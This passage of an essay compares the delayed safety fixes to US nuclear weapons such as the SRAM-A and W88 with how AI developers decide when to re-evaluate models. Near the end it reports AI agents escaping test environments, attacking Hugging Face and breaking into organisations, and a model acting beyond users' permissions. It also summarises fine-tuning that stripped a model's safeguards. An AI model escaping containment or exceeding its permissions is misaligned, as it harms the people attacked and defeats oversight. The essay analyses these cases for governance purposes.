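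They commissioned studies instead. Stevens calls most of the response delaying actions. He had campaigned for the changes himself, so he was hardly neutral, but he also praises the technical quality of the main study, in which the military and the laboratories rated how each weapon would behave in an accident. Meanwhile Sandia's engineers kept showing visitors burned and crushed weapon parts. By mid-1985 they had given about 245 briefings, and about 800 people from outside Sandia had attended, so ignorance can't explain much of the delay after that.

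### Why officials resisted

Defense Department policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which in practice let military needs limit safety. Officers also had some reason to distrust safety devices. The journalist Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that in the 1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine missile's warhead caused so much trouble that the Navy lost confidence the warhead would work, and all the warheads had to be replaced.

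Schlosser gives an official estimate of $360 million to refit the Air Force's two most widely used bombs. The Defense Nuclear Agency objected that the work would probably take money away from future weapons. At an assumed cost of $100 billion for an accidental nuclear explosion, the refit would have been worth its price if it lowered the chance of one, over the bombs' remaining service, by more than about 1 in 280. Officials who thought the risk was practically zero could oppose the refit as honestly as Peurifoy supported it. Neither side could measure the probability, so the result depended on which side had to prove its case.

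**Planned replacement.** A planned replacement justifies delaying repairs to an old weapon only if the replacement has a firm date and somebody limits the danger until then. In 1974 it was sensible to avoid paying for repairs to weapons that were about to retire, but the argument became weaker every year they stayed in service. The SRAM-A, the short-range bomber missile whose warhead lacked the new devices, was supposed to be replaced by the SRAM II. The SRAM II was still in development in 1990, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled it the following year.

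In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to schedule some refits, provided they did not interfere with buying new weapons. The first modifications began in 1984, ten years after Fowler's letter. According to Schlosser, work on one of the main bombs stopped a year later because the money had run out.

Peurifoy had more success with new weapons, because he refused to approve any design that lacked the devices. By 1990, 52% of the stockpile had them, according to the House Armed Services Committee's expert panel. Most of that progress probably came from new weapons entering service. The panel wrote that the remaining 48% did not meet the established safety criteria and had yet to be retired or modernised.

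### Clark, Moe and the SRAM-A

In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, reviewed how the government managed its nuclear weapons. The group found it "distressing" that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984, although the technology to make them safer was available in 1973. Congress adopted one of its recommendations and created the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials from the Defense and Energy departments would receive warnings and deal with safety problems. But one of the council's three seats belonged to an Energy Department official whose post was filled by temporary staff for more than three years.

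Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had also worked in the White House, led the next review in 1988. His panel concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials fixed the known problems. The panel called for a dedicated safety committee under the council, and officials set one up more than a year later.

The SRAM-A had become Moe's main example. Stevens records how hard it was to get anyone to decide about it:

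| Date | What people at Sandia tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | Peurifoy invited the council to a briefing, through the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme | No reply |
| March 1988 | Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the undersecretary of energy | Salgado agreed that it was serious and referred him to the same acting head |
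| Early 1989 | Welber signed a letter of concern, which he had softened and addressed to a lower level to protect good relations | No reply |
| April 1989 | Peurifoy briefed a visiting senator, John Glenn | Glenn promised to take it up with the energy secretary, James Watkins |
| 1989 | Staff tried to include the missile in the annual safety report to the president | Junior officers on the departments' staffs resisted |

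Moe later recalled the Air Force's best arguments. It had improved its fire precautions since the B-52 engine fire of 1980, and the remaining old weapons would soon leave service. But better fire precautions did not change what the warhead might do if a fire reached it, and people had been promising replacements since 1974.

The matter moved quickly once it was public. On 23 May 1990, officials told a Senate committee that all US nuclear weapons were now safe. The Los Angeles Times reported that, at the same hearing, the directors of the three weapons laboratories said the SRAM-A should come off alert bombers. One of them, Sandia president Albert Narath, had opposed Peurifoy's proposal in 1974, when he was a vice president. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew the missiles from alert in June and made the decision permanent in December.

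The missiles had stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Fowler's letter. If the chance of a serious accident was 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk would have been easy to ignore in any single year but would have added up to about 1.5% over the delay. The withdrawal was also incomplete, and the House Armed Services Committee's panel pointed out that missiles kept in reserve might be put back on the bombers in a crisis, when crews would be under the greatest stress.

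Other warnings got a much faster response. In the early 1970s a Sandia analyst, Jack Hickman, found that a single fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint, a missile for shooting down other missiles. The Sprint had not yet entered service, and engineers corrected the circuits. Where there was no time for this, new rules kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo. Another study, begun in 1973, examined how the AEC and its successor moved weapons around the country. The agency responded by suspending air shipments, adding insulation to its railway wagons and buying safer trailers.

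The agency could change its own transport, and the Army did not yet depend on the Sprint. But Fowler was asking the Air Force to restrict weapons it already had and thought it needed. Whether a warning was acted on probably depended less on the strength of the evidence than on whether the recipient could act without asking someone else to give something up.

### The W88 and "all the current standards"

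On the day of the Senate hearing, Cheney also defended the W88, the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. The Washington Post had reported that investigators thought burning missile propellant could make the warhead scatter radioactive material or even detonate. Cheney replied that the W88 was a safe weapon "when properly and safely deployed" and that it "does meet all the current nuclear explosive safety standards" (Los Angeles Times).

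These are two claims, and the experts who examined them that year did not fully agree with Cheney or with each other. Kidder, the Livermore physicist, broadly supported Cheney on compliance. In answers to questions from a House committee chairman, he wrote that warheads with less sensitive explosive would clearly make the missile safer, but the tests so far suggested that current requirements did not demand the change. The House Armed Services Committee's panel thought compliance was still an open question, and wanted more data to show "how well, or whether" the missile and its warhead met modern safety standards.

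The panel worried about an accident that could happen while a crane was loading a missile into a submarine. The Trident II could carry eight warheads in a ring around its third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. Fragments could then hit a warhead from the side in several places at once. One-point safety does not cover simultaneous impacts, so a warhead could meet that standard and still behave unpredictably in this accident. There was also no numerical standard for scattering plutonium. Cheney could therefore have been right about every numerical limit without settling whether an accident could scatter plutonium over people living near a submarine base.

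The standard for explosives also had an exception. The two departments had agreed to use the less sensitive kind in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out. It gives about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the more sensitive kind, so it would have made the warhead heavier. In 1983, officials wanted the missile to fly as far as possible with all eight warheads. Using the safer explosive would have meant slightly less powerful warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Changing the propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. Officials also judged that the safety benefit was minor, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

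That choice was defensible in 1983, but some of the reasons for it had weakened by 1990. The Cold War was ending, and the panel expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, the missile could carry safer explosive and propellant and might even fly further. Production had also stopped because the plant that made the plutonium parts had closed, so the government had an unusually good opportunity to redesign the weapon. An exception justified by a military need should end when that need ends, and the panel asked for a prompt review of whether this one still made sense.

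Another, cheaper remedy was to fit the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, so that a loading accident could not set them off. The Navy's standard practice, however, was to load missiles with the warheads attached. Kidder also thought that submarine warheads could do without the safer explosive only if the Navy took correspondingly greater care in handling them. "Properly and safely deployed" was therefore an important condition of Cheney's claim, and a reviewer would have needed to check it at the dockside.

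The government kept the design, and the W88 is still in service. A refurbishment that entered production in 2021 gave it fresh explosive of the same conventional type. The safety record since 1990 is consistent with Cheney's confidence, but it can't establish how the warhead would behave in a loading accident, because none has happened in that time.

Kidder applied the same distinction to the rest of the stockpile. More than half of the weapons had designs at least 20 years old and lacked important modern safety features. He described them as below modern standards but did not call them unsafe. Knowing which of these descriptions applies to a weapon helps someone decide what to fix first, but a certificate marked only "approved" leaves that information out.

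### Who has to prove what

The House Armed Services Committee's panel held that, in such disputes, whoever called a weapon safe had to prove it. The panel also wanted missing data treated as a safety concern in its own right. It said the secretaries of defense and energy should hear about any known fault, and any lack of data needed for a sound judgement, before a weapon went ahead.

This would have changed the argument over the SRAM-A. When the new safety committee finally commissioned a study of the missile, the terms required specific probabilities, though the Energy Department had long held that nobody could predict how the old hardware would behave in a fire. If critics must supply a number that nobody can calculate, the weapon stays in service by default. The study supported the critics when it was finished in July 1990, but Cheney had taken the missiles off alert a month earlier. He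 could act without the final number because the step was easy to reverse.

Taken literally, the rule would ground every weapon, because no test can confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident. The panel wrote that "How safe is safe enough?" has no clear answer. Caution can also be dangerous, because taking weapons off alert might in some circumstances make an enemy more willing to attack. The officers who cared about readiness were worried about this.

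The rule makes more sense as a way to decide what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. People who want to keep operating a system should have to show why, and if they can't, the default should be the least disruptive restriction that removes most of the danger. That meant leaving the SRAM-A missiles off the bombers, and it could have meant fitting the W88 warheads later. Each restriction would need a review date so that it doesn't become permanent through neglect.

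### What should reopen an AI evaluation

Nuclear weapons change slowly, and the SRAM-A's approval went out of date mostly because engineers learned more. An AI model's approval can go out of date in weeks. The developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or let customers adapt it. Attackers may also find a way round its safeguards even if nobody has changed the model.

Developers and governments have tried several ways to decide when to test again. Some use "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

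| Rule | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in customising and prompting the model |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
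| EU code of practice | A material change in the model's abilities, tools or use, or a serious incident; for the most capable models, normally at least every six months |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model, for which the developer must publish a report |

Numerical triggers are harder to dispute, but they can miss changes made after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated that many additions, such as tools and better prompting, improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. These additions usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A trigger based only on training would miss these gains, so a time limit like Anthropic's is a useful addition.

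Small updates can also stay below a threshold for retesting. Suppose each update increases effective compute by 30%, and a fourfold increase triggers a full test. A developer that compares each version with the one before will never have to test again, whereas comparing each version with the last fully tested one would trigger a test at the sixth update.

Terms such as "significant", "material" and "substantially modified" cover more kinds of change, but someone has to interpret them, usually the developer. Customisation should clearly count. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. A reviewer who had evaluated only the original model would have learned very little about what customers could do with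 their customised versions.

The best trigger for a new evaluation is probably a change to anything on a list of the assumptions behind the approval. If evaluators assumed that a model had no internet access, then giving it a browser should reopen the evaluation, even if the model has had no further training. A time limit, like the four months that Google DeepMind expected its safety case to last, is a useful backstop because somebody then has to look again even if nobody has noticed a change.

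### When the developer changes the standard

Developers can also change what happens after a bad result. When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

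The argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead and the world may be no safer. Like the military's argument about readiness, this may be true, but it makes the decision depend on something outsiders find hard to check, in this case how far ahead the company thinks it is. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so a warning that would have required a pause under the old policy might now lead only to a report.

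Anthropic may still stop despite the change. In August 2026, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The old pledge would not have guaranteed a pause either, since the company could rewrite it. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies can also change a framework because they have found their old rules inadequate. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

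California's SB 53 makes these changes easier to see. A large developer must publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the framework. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company can comply with a permissive one, just as the W88 complied with a rule that had an exception for competing needs. Someone who reads in 2027 that a company "complied with its safety policy" should find out which version it complied with and what the previous one would have required.

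### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its users had not permitted. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead, so its decision shows that companies do not always explain away bad results.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The model was not yet on the market, so no customers depended on it, and the company that ran the tests also controlled the release. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that escaped from their test environments, and had paused training only days earlier because of another escape. The Sprint's faulty circuits were similarly easy to deal with before the missile entered service. Withdrawing a model that millions of people and businesses already used for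 work would be harder for OpenAI, and closer to taking the SRAM-A off the bombers.

Shelving a public release also leaves some of the risk in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a model can do harm without reaching a customer. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That requires OpenAI to show that training is safe, as the 1990 panel wanted, but OpenAI still judges whether it has done so. Outsiders would learn more if the company published the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and the result it would need to pass, and named whoever can overrule the decision.

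A developer could publish the same four facts about every serious open finding: when somebody reported it, who is responsible for fixing it, what restriction applies until it is fixed, and when that restriction comes up for review. Sensitive details could go to a regulator instead. Fowler's 1974 letter contained most of this, including a timetable and a temporary restriction, but nobody who read it had to answer by a set date.
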